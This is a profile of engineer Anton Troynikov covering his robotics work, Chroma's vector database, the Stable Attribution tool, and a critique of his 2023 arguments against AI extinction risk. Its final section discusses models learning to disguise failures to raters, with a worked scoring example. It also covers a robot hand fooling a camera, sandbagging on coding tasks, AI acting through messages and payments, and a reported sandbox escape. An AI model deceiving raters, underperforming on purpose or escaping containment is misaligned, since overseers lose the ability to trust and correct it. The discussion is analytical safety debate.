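# Anton Troynikov: career and public views, from robotics to Chroma and American Terawatt

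## Education, robotics work and a viral thread, to 2021

Anton Troynikov is an engineer who helped start Chroma, an open-source database for AI applications, and now runs American Terawatt, which develops power transmission for large electricity users. Podcast hosts also ask him about AI itself. In early 2023, he spent part of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chroma and Stable Attribution's Anton Troynikov on embedding and our future*, an interview mostly about databases, on "doomerism hysteria" and what worried him instead. He has discussed AI policy and the industry's public messaging on Members of Technical Staff's *The Real Perception of AI, with Anton Troynikov*. He spent years working on computer vision, and the details of that work bear on how much weight his opinions about AI can carry.

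Details of Troynikov's early career are incomplete, and he tends to mention it only in passing. The fullest outline is AI Engineer's *Anton Troynikov*, an unsigned speaker's biography from a conference for AI developers. It is the only source for several of his jobs.

Troynikov was born in Ukraine, grew up in Australia and later lived in Germany for several years. In Lighthouse's *Anton Troynikov*, he describes himself as "from here and there". He studied computer engineering and economics at the University of Melbourne, according to AI Engineer. His bachelor's thesis was on neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting many internal weights. He trained his first network in 2010, according to *Anton Troynikov* (2025), a short biography from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. He may well have trained it for the thesis, though neither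 he nor his biographers connect the two.

Neural networks were an odd choice for a student in 2010. They had been out of fashion for years, and the field turned around only in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In Software Engineering Daily's podcast interview *Chroma’s Vector Database with Anton Troynikov* (2024), Troynikov recalled that his thesis adviser "was very confused about why I was doing this". He joked that part of him almost wished he had stuck with the subject, since he would by now be "a venerable AI researcher". He went into engineering instead, so his claim to expertise rests on systems he worked on rather than a long run of academic research.

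He did graduate studies in robotics at the Technical University of Munich, and describes the subject to Lighthouse as applied mathematics and computer science. He chose it because he thought it was the next frontier of technology, and he traces his interest to watching space shuttle launches on television as a child. It is unclear whether he finished the degree. Lighthouse says he went to graduate school and AI Engineer says he was "pursuing" graduate studies, but neither mentions him receiving a degree.

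### The robotics jobs

According to AI Engineer's biography, Troynikov interned at Google after Munich and then co-founded Geddit, a startup in Berlin. The biography doesn't include the internship's date or team, or describe Geddit's product. Troynikov has mentioned spending several years in Germany, which is consistent with living in both cities, but little else supports the Berlin episode.

Troynikov then worked in robotics and computer vision. AI Engineer lists three pieces of work: mapping from vehicle cameras, perception for collaborative robots, and engineering at Iris Automation. It names an employer only for the last and gives no dates, so their order is uncertain.

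A car's camera photographs the same kerb, sign or lamp post from many positions as the car drives past. Mapping software then works out where the camera was for each picture, and where each object must be for all the pictures to be consistent. Done well, this produces a map precise enough for a driverless car to use to locate itself.

A collaborative robot, usually an arm, shares its workspace with people instead of working inside a safety cage. One common safety method is to slow or stop the arm as someone approaches, so its sensors must detect the person and keep measuring the distance. Someone walking briskly covers about 1.6 metres a second. If the system needs half a second to detect them and brake, the arm must begin stopping while they are at least 80 centimetres out of reach, plus a margin for measurement error.

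Iris Automation made computer vision for drones. On Product Hunt, the company offered drone manufacturers in agriculture, inspection and mining a light, "passive" alternative to the large, expensive and power-hungry systems then on sale. A passive sensor, such as a camera, only receives light, whereas radar sends out a signal and detects the echo. Troynikov's biography gives only the name Iris Automation, which presumably refers to this company, and there is no record of what he built there.

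Troynikov also reportedly worked at Nuro, a Californian developer of driverless delivery vehicles. AI Engineer does not list Nuro, and the claim is too weakly supported to rely on.

### Measuring distance with two cameras

All of this work belongs to machine perception, which Troynikov described to Software Engineering Daily as the part of applied AI "where you get computers to understand the world". He said he had worked in it for seven years. He gave no dates, but if those years ran unbroken until Chroma's founding in 2022, they began in about 2015. *Intelligent Robotic Perception Systems*, a chapter on the field, lists object detection, pedestrian detection, activity recognition and scene understanding among the field's applications. It also links perception closely to action, because robots learn from sensor data in order to react and make decisions.

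The following textbook example about distance, which is unrelated to any particular project of his, shows why this is hard.

Two identical cameras sit side by side, facing the same way, with a baseline, B, of 12 centimetres between them. Each has a focal length, f, of 800 pixels, which determines how much it magnifies. A post stands in front of them at an unknown depth, Z. Because the cameras view the post from slightly different positions, it appears in a different column of each image. The shift between the columns is the disparity, d.

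Similar triangles connect these quantities. Suppose the post stands a distance X to the right of the line along which the left camera points. In the left image it then appears fX/Z pixels to the right of centre. The right camera sits B further to the right, so in its image the post appears at f(X − B)/Z. Subtract the second position from the first and X drops out:

d = fB / Z, and therefore Z = fB / d

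If the post has shifted by 16 pixels, its depth is 800 × 0.12 ÷ 16, or 6 metres.

If the software's measurement of the shift is off by one pixel, at 15, the answer becomes 6.4 metres. That 40-centimetre error might not matter to a slow-moving car, but it uses up half of the safety margin in the robot-arm example above. At 60 metres the true disparity is only 1.6 pixels, so the same one-pixel error puts the post at 160 metres if the reading is too low, or at about 37 if it is too high. For small errors in the shift, the error in distance grows with the square of the distance, so it is about a hundred times larger for an object ten times as far away. Engineers can reduce it by using sharper cameras or setting them further apart. A mapping car can also treat two pictures from one moving camera as a pair, with the distance driven between them as the baseline.

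Applying the formula is also easier than the step before it, in which the software has to decide which pixel in the right image shows the same point as a given pixel in the left. This can go wrong on a blank wall, which has no features to match, on a picket fence, where many patches look alike, and on a patch of glare, which may appear in only one image. A common approach is to describe each small patch as a list of numbers and then look in the other image for the patch with the most similar list. (Chroma's database would later run the same sort of search over text.) A wrong match gives a precise-looking but false distance, which the robot then uses to plan its next move.

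Robot perception remains an unsolved problem. In *Expanding robot perception*, Chu (2025) quotes the MIT roboticist Luca Carlone calling it "a big bottleneck" in developing robots that help people in the real world.

Judging by his interviews, Troynikov came away from these years mostly with a complaint about method. He told Software Engineering Daily that he and his future co-founder had both worked on applied AI and found that it lacked good engineering principles; in practice it tended to be "fingerpainting alchemy". On The Cognitive Revolution he said that academic researchers show a model works by scoring it on accepted, fixed benchmarks, while data outside the laboratory keeps changing. A vision system trained on summer streets, for example, may encounter snow, and its owners then have to decide whether to retrain it, on which pictures, and how to tell if it has got worse. He said he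 had noticed this mismatch before he started Chroma. The observation is fair and many practitioners share it, but he presents it as a general lesson and does not tie it to an incident at any named employer.

### Meta and Reality Labs

The other employer in the record is Meta, the owner of Facebook. AI Engineer's outline, the longest available, omits Meta. The announcer who introduces the Software Engineering Daily episode says that he previously worked there but names no team. The most specific description is on the website of his own company, Chroma, where *Anton Teaches Packy AI Ep. 1* (2022) describes him as a "former Meta Reality Labs Research Engineer and Roboticist". The show notes for the same podcast episode, Not Boring's *Anton Teaches Packy AI*, contain the identical sentence, so the two pages amount to one source. It is a fairly good source, because Troynikov co-presented the series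 and would probably have corrected a mistake about his own career on his company's site.

"Reality Labs Research Engineer" is ambiguous. It could mean a research engineer somewhere in Reality Labs, Meta's organisation for wearables and the metaverse, or an engineer in Reality Labs Research, its smaller research arm. Andrew Bosworth established Reality Labs in 2017, according to his Meta company biography, *Andrew ‘Boz’ Bosworth*. The research arm began as Oculus Research and became Facebook Reality Labs in 2018, according to an editor's note on *Inventing the Future*, an essay by its then chief, Abrash. Facebook took the name Meta only in October 2021. If Troynikov left before founding Chroma, much of his time there probably fell under the old name, and "Facebook" and "Meta" in accounts of his career would then refer to the same job.

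It is reasonable to accept that Troynikov worked at Reality Labs as an engineer, but how long he stayed and what he worked on are not on record. According to a more recent Meta job advertisement, machine perception at Reality Labs Research involves software for head-worn devices such as the Project Aria glasses. The software reconstructs rooms and objects in three dimensions and tracks how the wearer moves. His background would suit that kind of work, but the advertisement is not evidence that he did it.

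### The Soviet Union thread

Troynikov, who writes on Twitter as @atroyn, first reached a large audience with a thread he posted there on 5 July 2018. The thread, which was unrelated to robotics, listed things that happen in Silicon Valley and also happened in the Soviet Union. In one entry, people wait years for a car they have ordered and then find that it is badly made. This was true of Soviet motorists, and it was a common complaint about Tesla during its production trouble that summer. Other entries describe five adults sharing a two-room flat, workers doing drudgery while being promised the colonisation of the solar system, and an economy centrally planned with algorithms that their users do not fully understand.

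Business Insider covered Troynikov's thread on 9 July 2018, four days after he posted it. Wolfe (2018), in *A list of the similarities between Silicon Valley and the Soviet Union*, reported that it had gone viral over the weekend and described it as a tongue-in-cheek comparison between working for a company like Tesla or Amazon and working in the USSR. Wolfe gives no figures, so it is unclear how many people saw it.

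The thread is satire and doesn't attempt a fair comparison. For example, an engineer who disliked Amazon could resign. It also doesn't show that he had a settled contempt for the place. In his profile by Lighthouse, a company that arranges American visas, he praises America and admires people who believe in "the possibility of the impossible", citing the moon landing. He mocked promises of space colonies, but he had grown up wanting to be at the launches. These attitudes are consistent if he was mocking the gap between the grand promises and the daily work, rather than the ambition itself.

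The thread brought him public notice more than four years before he began explaining AI to a general audience. He started in November 2022 by taking Packy McCormick, who writes the business newsletter Not Boring, through the research paper behind modern language models. Podcast notes from June 2025 still describe him as a writer, calling him a "startup founder and essayist" (Podchaser, *Anton Troynikov*, 2025).

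## Founding Chroma and tracing AI images to their sources, 2022 to early 2023

Troynikov started Chroma in 2022 with Jeff Huber, a longtime friend. He told Software Engineering Daily that perhaps 70% of their conversations had been about founding companies.

Huber, who became chief executive, grew up in North Carolina and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in about 2012 to work at early-stage startups. He gave this account in *Chroma’s Jeff Huber on Vector Databases and Getting AI into Production*, a 2023 podcast interview by the venture capital firm Madrona. His previous company, Standard Cyborg, joined the startup programme Y Combinator in early 2015. It later wrote open-source software that turned readings from the iPhone's depth sensor into 3D scans, and worked with companies that wanted to fit helmets, glasses and cycling shoes. This work was close to Troynikov's field, machine perception.

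Both men had found it hard to turn a machine-learning demo into a reliable product. Huber said part of the trouble was the wait for results. A team would have people label what each additional picture showed, retrain the model, and learn two to four weeks later whether it had improved.

Chroma's first product told teams which data to label next to improve their model most. It did this by analysing the data in the model's latent space, where the model represents each input as a list of numbers. Troynikov described the method only in outline, but a vision system trained on summer streets illustrates the general idea. More summer pictures will land near the old ones in latent space, so labelling them adds little. Labelling a cluster of snowy streets far from any labelled data is a better use of time.

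Huber later admitted in Evil Martians' *Jeff Huber, co-founder of Chroma* that this was a hunch. He said the founders had no direct evidence that it would work, and that most investors' eyes "glazed over" when they heard about latent space. Chroma still raised a pre-seed round in May 2022, led by Anthony Goldbloom of AIX Ventures, James Cham of Bloomberg Beta, and Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross of AI Grant. Chroma (2023) announced the round the following spring without giving the amount.

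### From a labelling tool to a database

The labelling product needed to store and search embeddings. The founders tried the vector databases then on sale but found them too hard to install on a customer's machine, so they built their own. Troynikov told Software Engineering Daily that in late November 2022 they realised this storage system was more useful than the product on top of it. Developers were starting to build applications on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and many of them also needed to store and search embeddings.

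In December Huber asked for opinions from people who were tweeting about embeddings and LangChain, a new toolkit for building such applications. They too wanted something easier to use. Many had large followings, so he had accidentally told some of the most vocal early adopters about Chroma before it came out.

Chroma released the database on 14 February 2023. Huber remembers launching on Valentine's Day, a day late because of a bug. Troynikov told The Cognitive Revolution that the launch was on a Tuesday, as 14 February was that year. The company's announcement of 7 April says the launch was five weeks before that, in early March, but the founders' accounts agree with each other and are more specific.

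That announcement reported 35,000 downloads in the previous month and an $18 million seed round led by Astasia Myers of Quiet Capital. By about August, according to Huber, total downloads had passed 1.5 million, with more than 600,000 in the latest 30 days. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems often download a package each time they run, but growth on that scale is hard to explain without real demand. The software was free, and the company planned to charge for a hosted version. On its "About" page, Chroma promised that any feature useful to an individual developer would stay open source.

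### How retrieval works

Most of the early users wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about their own documents. A language model has never seen a company's private files, and if someone asks about them it may make up an answer. Retrieval gets round this in four steps:

1. The developer splits the documents into passages and runs each one through an embedding model, which turns it into a list of numbers. The database stores each list alongside its text.
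2. When a user asks a question, the same embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers.
3. The database finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's.
4. The application gives those passages to the language model along with the question, and the model writes an answer from them.

Embedding, the first step, was already cheap. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, cited a price of $40 to embed every transcript of Joe Rogan's podcast, about 100,000 pages.

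"Closest" in the third step often means the highest cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction. To calculate it, multiply the lists together position by position, add up the results, and divide by the lengths of both lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Say a customer's question, "Can I get my money back?", has the embedding (1, 0). A passage on refunds is at (0.8, 0.6) and one on delivery times is at (0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so there is nothing to divide by:

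refunds: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8

delivery: 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6

The refund passage wins, although it shares no important word with the question. An ordinary keyword search for "money back" might have missed it.

Troynikov exaggerated when he said that this technique "pretty much suppresses hallucination", a model's tendency to make up facts. A nearest-neighbour search returns the nearest passage even when nothing in the collection answers the question, and the model may then give a confident answer based on irrelevant text. Chroma was aware of the problem and, in its April announcement, promised a feature to tell developers whether the retrieved passages were relevant.

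### Exact and approximate search

The simplest way to find the embeddings nearest to a query is exact search, which compares the query with every embedding in the database. Troynikov told The Cognitive Revolution that exact search has "n squared complexity", where n is the number of stored embeddings, and that this starts to become a problem above about 10,000 items.

This is wrong for a single query. One query over 10,000 embeddings takes 10,000 comparisons, and doubling the collection doubles the work. The number of comparisons grows quadratically only if you compare every embedding with every other, which for 10,000 items means about 50 million pairs. He may have been thinking of a system that runs a search for each new item, where the total does grow that way. With 1,536 numbers per embedding, a common length at the time, one exact query over 10,000 items needs about 15 million multiplications,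 which a laptop can do in milliseconds. Many small applications could therefore have used exact search.

Searching a large collection requires a shortcut, so Chroma used HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world graphs), a method that Yury Malkov and Dmitry Yashunin developed. It links each embedding to some of its neighbours and arranges the links in layers. The top layer holds a few widely spaced embeddings, and the bottom layer holds all of them. A search starts at the top, keeps moving to linked embeddings that are closer to the query, and drops down a layer when it can get no closer.

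Troynikov described the time for such a search as flat, or approximately flat, however many embeddings there are. This is a small exaggeration, because the time tends to grow with the logarithm of n, the number of embeddings. Going from 10,000 embeddings to a million makes an HNSW search take only about one and a half times as long. An exact search takes 100 times as long, so "n squared" is a serious mistake.

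A search that follows links can miss the true nearest neighbour. Troynikov estimated that this happens in about one in every 100 queries. The actual rate depends on the data and the settings, because a developer can make the search follow more links, which reduces misses but takes longer.

Vector databases already existed in 2023. Chroma's founders argued that theirs was more convenient and better suited to AI applications, but they did not claim to have invented a better search algorithm. In Chroma's *Why an Open-Source Embedding Database?* (2023), the transcript of a podcast interview, Troynikov said that older vector databases served web search and product recommendations. They typically held one index of perhaps a billion items, which engineers updated in batches every day or month. An AI application might instead need thousands of indexes, such as one for each user, each holding hundreds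 of thousands of items and changing constantly. Chroma also ran inside the developer's own program after a one-line installation, and its default embedding model let beginners enter text without handling vectors.

Huber was scathing about established database companies adding vector search to their products, which he compared to putting racing tyres on a Honda Accord. He had an obvious interest in saying so and offered no measurements. He was more candid about vector search itself, and told Madrona it was not obvious that cosine similarity would still be the main tool 18 months later.

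### Stable Attribution

Shortly before the database came out, Troynikov's team released Stable Attribution, a website that used similarity search to look for the sources of AI-generated images. Users uploaded a picture made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, and the site showed the training images that had supposedly gone into it. Chroma's *Anton Teaches Packy AI Ep. 6* (2023), published on 10 February, described the tool as able to identify the images "which most contributed to the generated image". The tool was possible because Stable Diffusion's makers had used LAION, a public dataset that lists billions of image links and captions, whereas OpenAI kept the training data for DALL-E 2 private.

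At the time, artists were angry that companies had trained image generators on their work without permission or payment. Troynikov thought the two sides were talking past each other and wanted to know if technology could bring them together, according to Science Times' *How Stable Attribution Creates AI-Generated Art, Determines Artist?* (2023), which summarises an interview he gave to IEEE Spectrum. If a tool could measure how much each training image contributed to a picture, the generator's owner could pay the contributors in proportion.

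Another motive, he told The Cognitive Revolution, was that he "didn't want Disney to own everything forever". He feared that a backlash against AI would lead to stricter copyright law, and that Disney would then claim anything that looked vaguely like a superhero. The fear is reasonable, but the tool was an odd defence against it, because software that traces pictures to their sources would be at least as useful to Disney's lawyers as to a freelance illustrator.

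The principled way to measure an image's influence is to remove it from the training data, train the model again and see whether the generated picture changes. Troynikov put the cost of training Stable Diffusion once at about $600,000. Testing a thousand suspect images one at a time would have cost $600 million, and testing all five billion in LAION, $3 quadrillion.

He looked to the model's training for a substitute. During training, Stable Diffusion receives a compressed version of a picture, called its latent, with random noise added, and learns to remove the noise using the caption as a guide. It would score perfectly if it could reproduce the latent of every training picture exactly. Latent space is also smooth, so a small change to a latent makes a small change to the picture. From this, Troynikov concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to treat the training images nearest to a generated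 picture as influences on it.

As the model builds a picture, its attention mechanism gives some parts of the data more weight than others, and an attention map records those weights. Troynikov then used this map to stretch and squeeze latent space before measuring which training images were nearest. For example, if a generated picture is at (5, 5), training image A at (5, 8) and training image B at (9, 5), then A is 3 units away and B is 4. Halving every first number and doubling every second one puts A 6 units away and B only 2, so B becomes the top match and its artist could get the credit instead of A's.

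The ranking was also rougher than it looked on the website. Troynikov said that the scores were good for ordering the images but meant little as proportions. That made them poorly suited to a scheme for paying people in proportion. The cut-off below which the tool ignored an image was "an arbitrary choice". The results were links to image files, often on hosting services, so the site had to ask visitors to fill in the creators' names.

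### The objections

Critics soon asked whether the tool found an image's sources or only similar images. A post on Open Education Global's forum, *Stable Attribution*, reported speculation that the tool's results were only similar images from the same dataset, and linked to a tweet by the artist Mat Dryhurst. FlowingData's *sources and attribution for ai generated images* (2023) described the tool as a search for the most similar images. For PC Gamer's *Put a name to the artwork behind AI art*, a reporter uploaded a generated picture of a giant PC walking through a forest. The matches included a product banner and a picture from a vocational school in Spain.

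The tool's results for photographs were more embarrassing. Labenz uploaded a snapshot of his children saying goodbye to friends at the front door. No AI had made it, so it had no training images behind it, but the tool still returned a set of matches. Troynikov agreed that such results were "not really meaningful". He had planned to reject pictures that lacked Stable Diffusion's watermark, but most hosted versions of the generator did not seem to add one. The tool would find neighbours for any picture, and its output did not show which of them, if any, had influenced it.

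The explanations were also inconsistent. The website described the most influential images as "the most visually similar ones", but Troynikov told Labenz that similarity to the model differed from similarity to the human eye, so the matches might look quite unlike the picture. This makes the tool hard to fault, because a match that looks right seems to confirm the method, while one that looks wrong may reflect a similarity that people cannot see.

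Troynikov openly acknowledged that nobody had compared Stable Attribution with the "gold standard" of removing images and retraining. He suggested doing so with a tiny model that only made pictures of something like flowers, and said he would if he had the computing time. He might then have to conclude, "everybody was right. This sucks." This was the right experiment, and it would have taken far less computing than retraining Stable Diffusion. Without it, the site should have said "similar images" instead of "attribution". The team later took the tool down and left a short farewell message.

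### What later research found

Researchers soon began building the tests that Stable Attribution had lacked. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) describes one approach. The researchers took an existing model and trained it a little further on a chosen object or a small set of artworks. They then knew at least one real influence on the pictures it made, and could check whether an attribution method found it. They trained more than 18,000 models this way. The test is useful but lenient, since an image from this small, final round of training should be easier to detect than one among billions.

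In August 2026, Dai and Gifford at MIT published an experiment much closer to the one Troynikov had proposed, in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*. They avoided retraining by building each image generator from several smaller models, each trained on a different selection of the images, and averaging their outputs. To find out what the generator would have made without a certain image, they switched off every smaller model trained on it.

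This works because each image is used to train a different set of components. With four components and two for each image, there are six possible pairs, enough for six images. If the pair trained on one image is switched off, every other image still has at least one active component. With 20 components and ten for each image, there are 184,756 combinations, in principle enough for every training set in the study.

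Dai and Gifford generated a picture, then regenerated it from the same random noise with one image, person or artist left out. They repeated this for every possible omission and recorded the largest change in the picture. Across 24 generators trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, that change shrank as the training set grew. They got the same result on a small scale with the traditional method, retraining from scratch 1,280 times on handwritten digits and leaving out a different image each time.

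They also tested attribution by similarity. For a generator trained on 1,336 artworks, the nearest training image to one of its pictures was *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. When they removed Campin's work, the generator made a noticeably different picture. For a generator trained on 50,000 artworks, the nearest image to one picture was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing everything by Jones hardly changed the picture. In general, the larger the training set, the more often the nearest image was misleading.

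The study did not test Stable Attribution, and its measures of similarity did not use attention maps. But if a generated picture stays much the same whichever training image you leave out, no single image is responsible for it, and a better measure would not find one. Labenz had suggested something similar in 2023, when he asked whether each image's true share might be infinitesimal, but Troynikov doubted it. For individual images in large training sets, the evidence now favours Labenz.

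Troynikov was right to insist that image generators sometimes copy their training images. Dai and Gifford cite earlier research in which commercial-scale models produced near-duplicates of training images about once in a million pictures. In those cases, a similarity search may well find the source.

Leaving out one item at a time can also hide a shared influence. If a dataset contains two copies of a painting, removing one may not change the output, though removing both would. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, discusses David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash*. A generator trained without any Hockney might still produce something like it, having learned from parodies and other pictures that echo it. Dai told Yavuz that this was ironic for anyone who regards training as infringement: "the more infringement you do, the less infringing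 the output is." Artists as a group still contributed, since there would be no generator without their work.

Researchers are still working on attribution. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) still relies on similarity. It compares small patches of the generated picture with patches of the training images, and needs no access to the model. *GUDA*, a method presented in 2026, estimates the effect of removing a whole group of images, such as those in one style. Groups look like the more promising target, and Dai and Gifford say their results do not rule out attribution to groups.

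This leaves little basis for paying individual artists according to their share in each picture. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) that courts and technologists will need other ways to assess copying. Troynikov's second idea for the tool has held up better because it only requires images to be similar. He thought people could use a generated picture as a search query to find human-made images with a look they liked and the artists who made them.

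## The case he made against AI extinction arguments, from 2023

Troynikov set out his views on whether AI could wipe out humanity in the last 20 minutes of his first interview with The Cognitive Revolution. Chroma's *The Embedding Revolution* (2023) dates the episode to 2 March 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for three months and OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4. Labenz, the host, introduced Troynikov as a man "selling shovels" in a gold rush. Troynikov had a commercial interest in AI's growth, though that doesn't make his arguments wrong.

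"I don't think we're gonna die," Troynikov said. He had looked for a convincing argument that AI would cause human extinction and had not yet found one. He said that, given his position, people were surprised by how much he had read of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that host much of the debate. But he did not know the article that Labenz considered the closest thing to a canonical argument, and asked for a link.

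### The missing steps

He mainly objected that every extinction story depends on a system of "incalculable and definitionally incomprehensible power". He said that anyone who is going to invoke magic might as well do it at the start. He suggested that people with this worry work on "sun alignment", because the sun is giant, dangerous and inscrutable, and actually exists.

This is a fair criticism of some stories. If you assume an AI can do anything, you have already assumed it can kill everyone. But you can sometimes predict a result without knowing the steps. A club player facing a modern chess program can't say which moves will beat him, but he can be confident of losing, because the program has a long record of beating stronger players and starts with as many pieces as he does. With only a king, it could not beat anyone. The extinction argument therefore depends on what an AI would start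 with, and on how far intelligence can make up for whatever else it lacks.

Labenz began his reply with an argument about how companies train their models, which he took from *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), by the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra. Developers give a model many kinds of task, people rate the results, and training adjusts the model to earn higher ratings. But the raters have biases and make mistakes. A capable enough model could learn both what is true and what the rater will reward, and wherever the two differ, training favours what the rater will reward.

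Suppose, as an invented example, that a model does a task properly 70% of the time. If it reports its failures, it scores 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, an average of 0.7. If it disguises its failures and the rater misses four in five of them, the average rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.94. Training that raises scores will then push the model towards disguising its failures, though nobody asked for it. Developers can respond by catching more disguised failures or by penalising those they catch. With these figures, honest reporting scores higher only if the penalty for each disguised failure caught is more than four times the reward for a success.

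Troynikov accepted this much ("so far, so good") and supplied an example, but then asked, "How does it follow from there that we're all going to die?" Cotra's article explains how it could lead there. Companies put many copies of the model to work, including on research that people can no longer follow, and a model that has learned to pursue high ratings has a reason to take control of whatever assigns them. Labenz did not get to this part of the argument, so Troynikov did not answer it.

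Others have since made similar complaints. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, wrote that "there is no standard argument to respond to". They are not neutral, since they run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book-length argument for AI extinction risk and judged its central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions. That is a much weaker verdict than "magic", because a person can think each step uncertain and still find the total risk alarming.

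### Fooling the rater

Troynikov also doubted that deception mattered. He asked what difference it makes if people can measure whether a model has done the job. His example came from *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a paper led by Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI. A model controlling a simulated robot hand had appeared on camera to be holding a ball when it was not. Troynikov replied that nothing depended on whether the hand held the ball, and that the real test in engineering is whether a machine performs its task in use.

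That works for lifting balls, since a factory would soon notice that its robot wasn't picking anything up. It works less well for a security review that finds no flaws, because there may have been none to find. Some results also come too late to help, as when medical advice causes harm ten years later. Stable Attribution, which Troynikov had just built, was another example. Its matches often looked persuasive, but nobody had measured whether the matched images had influenced the picture.

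A model might also do worse work than it is capable of, without saying so. Suppose it completes 30% of a set of coding tasks. Its developers can't tell from that score alone whether it could have done better, since the tasks may be hard. If it completes 50% of a second, equally difficult set, they know that something other than difficulty lowered its first score.

Troynikov could say that measuring the outcome exposes the problem here, as he expected. But the developers have to suspect a difference before they know what to compare, and few users of an AI system will make that comparison.

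### Control theory and the F-16

Troynikov said in the interview that what AI researchers call alignment "is called control theory everywhere else". Control theory is the engineering discipline of keeping a changing system on course by measuring and correcting it. Its basic device is the feedback loop. For example, a thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off, and then reads the temperature again.

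Troynikov's example was the F-16 fighter, which he said can fly only because engineers know how to control an unstable system. Its designers made it slightly unstable below the speed of sound so that it would be more agile. When a gust lifts the nose, the nose tends to keep rising. A computer measures the movement and adjusts the tail many times a second, faster than any pilot could.

A toy version takes one line of algebra. Let x be the nose's error in degrees, and suppose that it grows by 20% at each time step if nobody intervenes. The computer moves the tail by 0.7 units for each degree of error, and each unit of tail movement brings the nose back by b degrees. Then:

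next error = (1.2 − 0.7b) × x

If b is 1, the error halves at every step, so one degree becomes a half, then a quarter. Without the computer, the error would exceed six degrees after ten steps.

The engineer doesn't need to know b exactly, because the error shrinks for any value between about 0.3 and 3.1. This helps Troynikov's case, since it means people can control a system without fully understanding it. But at b = 3.5 the multiplier is −1.25, so each correction overshoots and the nose swings further every time. If b is negative, the tail pushes the wrong way and every correction increases the error.

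An F-16's engineers can estimate b in a wind tunnel, measure the nose's movement with a gyroscope and take the target from the pilot's stick. Equivalents are much harder to find for a language model. Developers want it to be honest, for example, but they have no instrument that measures honesty, so they usually rely on human ratings instead. A control loop responds to its sensor even when the reading is wrong. If a hot lamp is left beside a thermostat, the heating stays off and the house gets cold, though the loop is working perfectly. Cotra's argument fits this description well, because the model's own output can distort the ratings as the lamp distorts the thermostat's reading.

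Troynikov added that a neural network is a continuous, differentiable system and "we know how to deal with those". Differentiable means, roughly, that small changes in the input produce small, calculable changes in the output. This property is useful for training, but it doesn't make a system easy to steer. The equations used to forecast the weather are smooth too, and small errors still ruin a long forecast. A chatbot also picks one word at a time, so a tiny change in its internal numbers can change its answer from "yes" to "no", and everything it writes afterwards may follow from that word.

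He had also undercut the claim earlier in the same conversation by comparing machine learning to the first years of aviation. He said the Wright brothers were wrong about how their aircraft worked, and that early designers relied on intuition because they lacked engineering principles and even the tools to develop them. "That's where we're at today," he said of machine learning. If AI is at the stage aviation had reached when the Wrights flew in 1903, it can't yet be assumed to have the safety of the F-16, which first flew in 1974.

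He also agreed that existing models had undiscovered abilities. He pointed out that users had discovered that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers, with no new training. He called this a "capabilities overhang" and found it exciting, though a control engineer would find it awkward because the people responsible for the system don't know its full range of behaviour.

In 2023 Troynikov spoke as though alignment were already a branch of control engineering, though he may still be right that it will become one.

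### Whether a model has goals

Troynikov thought the real danger was treating the system as a person. "It doesn't have any goals. It's a computer system," he said, adding that it multiplies matrices and applies some further functions to the results.

That describes the machinery correctly, but it does little to answer the extinction argument. A chess program also consists of arithmetic, and its opponent should still expect it to make moves that lead to a win. Troynikov himself said at another point that models are "mechanistically pursuing an objective". The extinction argument requires only that, and doesn't depend on a model being conscious or wanting things the way a person does.

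A better version of his objection would take "goal" to mean a stable aim that a system carries from one situation to another and defends against interference. A chess program has no such aim. It will search for a win on the board, but it won't stop you unplugging it. Whether training gives language models such aims is an empirical question, and the fact that they run on arithmetic doesn't answer it.

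People who work on AI still disagree about whether to describe it as a tool or a creature. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, Emmett Shear of the AI company Softmax and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind debated whether alignment research should treat AIs as entities with values of their own rather than focus on control and following instructions. In 2023, Troynikov firmly held that AIs are tools.

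### Acting in the physical world

Troynikov said that whatever kills everyone has to obey physical law, and that "it's really hard to do things" in the physical world. He credited this view to his years in robotics. He thought the common comparison between editing genes and programming was misleading. He also said that chemical weapons are easier to make than to deploy, which is why attacks are rare. He understated how hard they are to make, but the added difficulty strengthens his point.

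This is his best argument, and his robotics experience is relevant to it. A robot that misjudges a distance by 40 centimetres fails no matter how well it can reason.

But an AI might not need a robot. People who run governments and companies work mostly by sending messages and spending money, while others do the physical work. Software that could do the same might get a laboratory to make something without anyone there knowing what it was for. Troynikov's obstacle would remain, since each step would give people more chances to notice. But its difficulty would depend on how well people check orders and payments, and his knowledge of robots is of little help in judging that.

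Computer systems do not reliably contain AI either. Fortune (2026) reported that two OpenAI models escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. Such an escape happens entirely in the world of information, where Troynikov always said action was easier. But it does weaken his comparison between a misbehaving AI and an out-of-control bulldozer, which he said we know how to deal with. A bulldozer is a single, visible machine that eventually runs out of fuel.

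He also objected to stories about secret toxins and tiny self-copying machines. He had seen no demonstration of the machines and thought they were science fiction. He argued that if such weapons were possible, a human using the same software could build them, so people should worry about the weapons rather than the AI.

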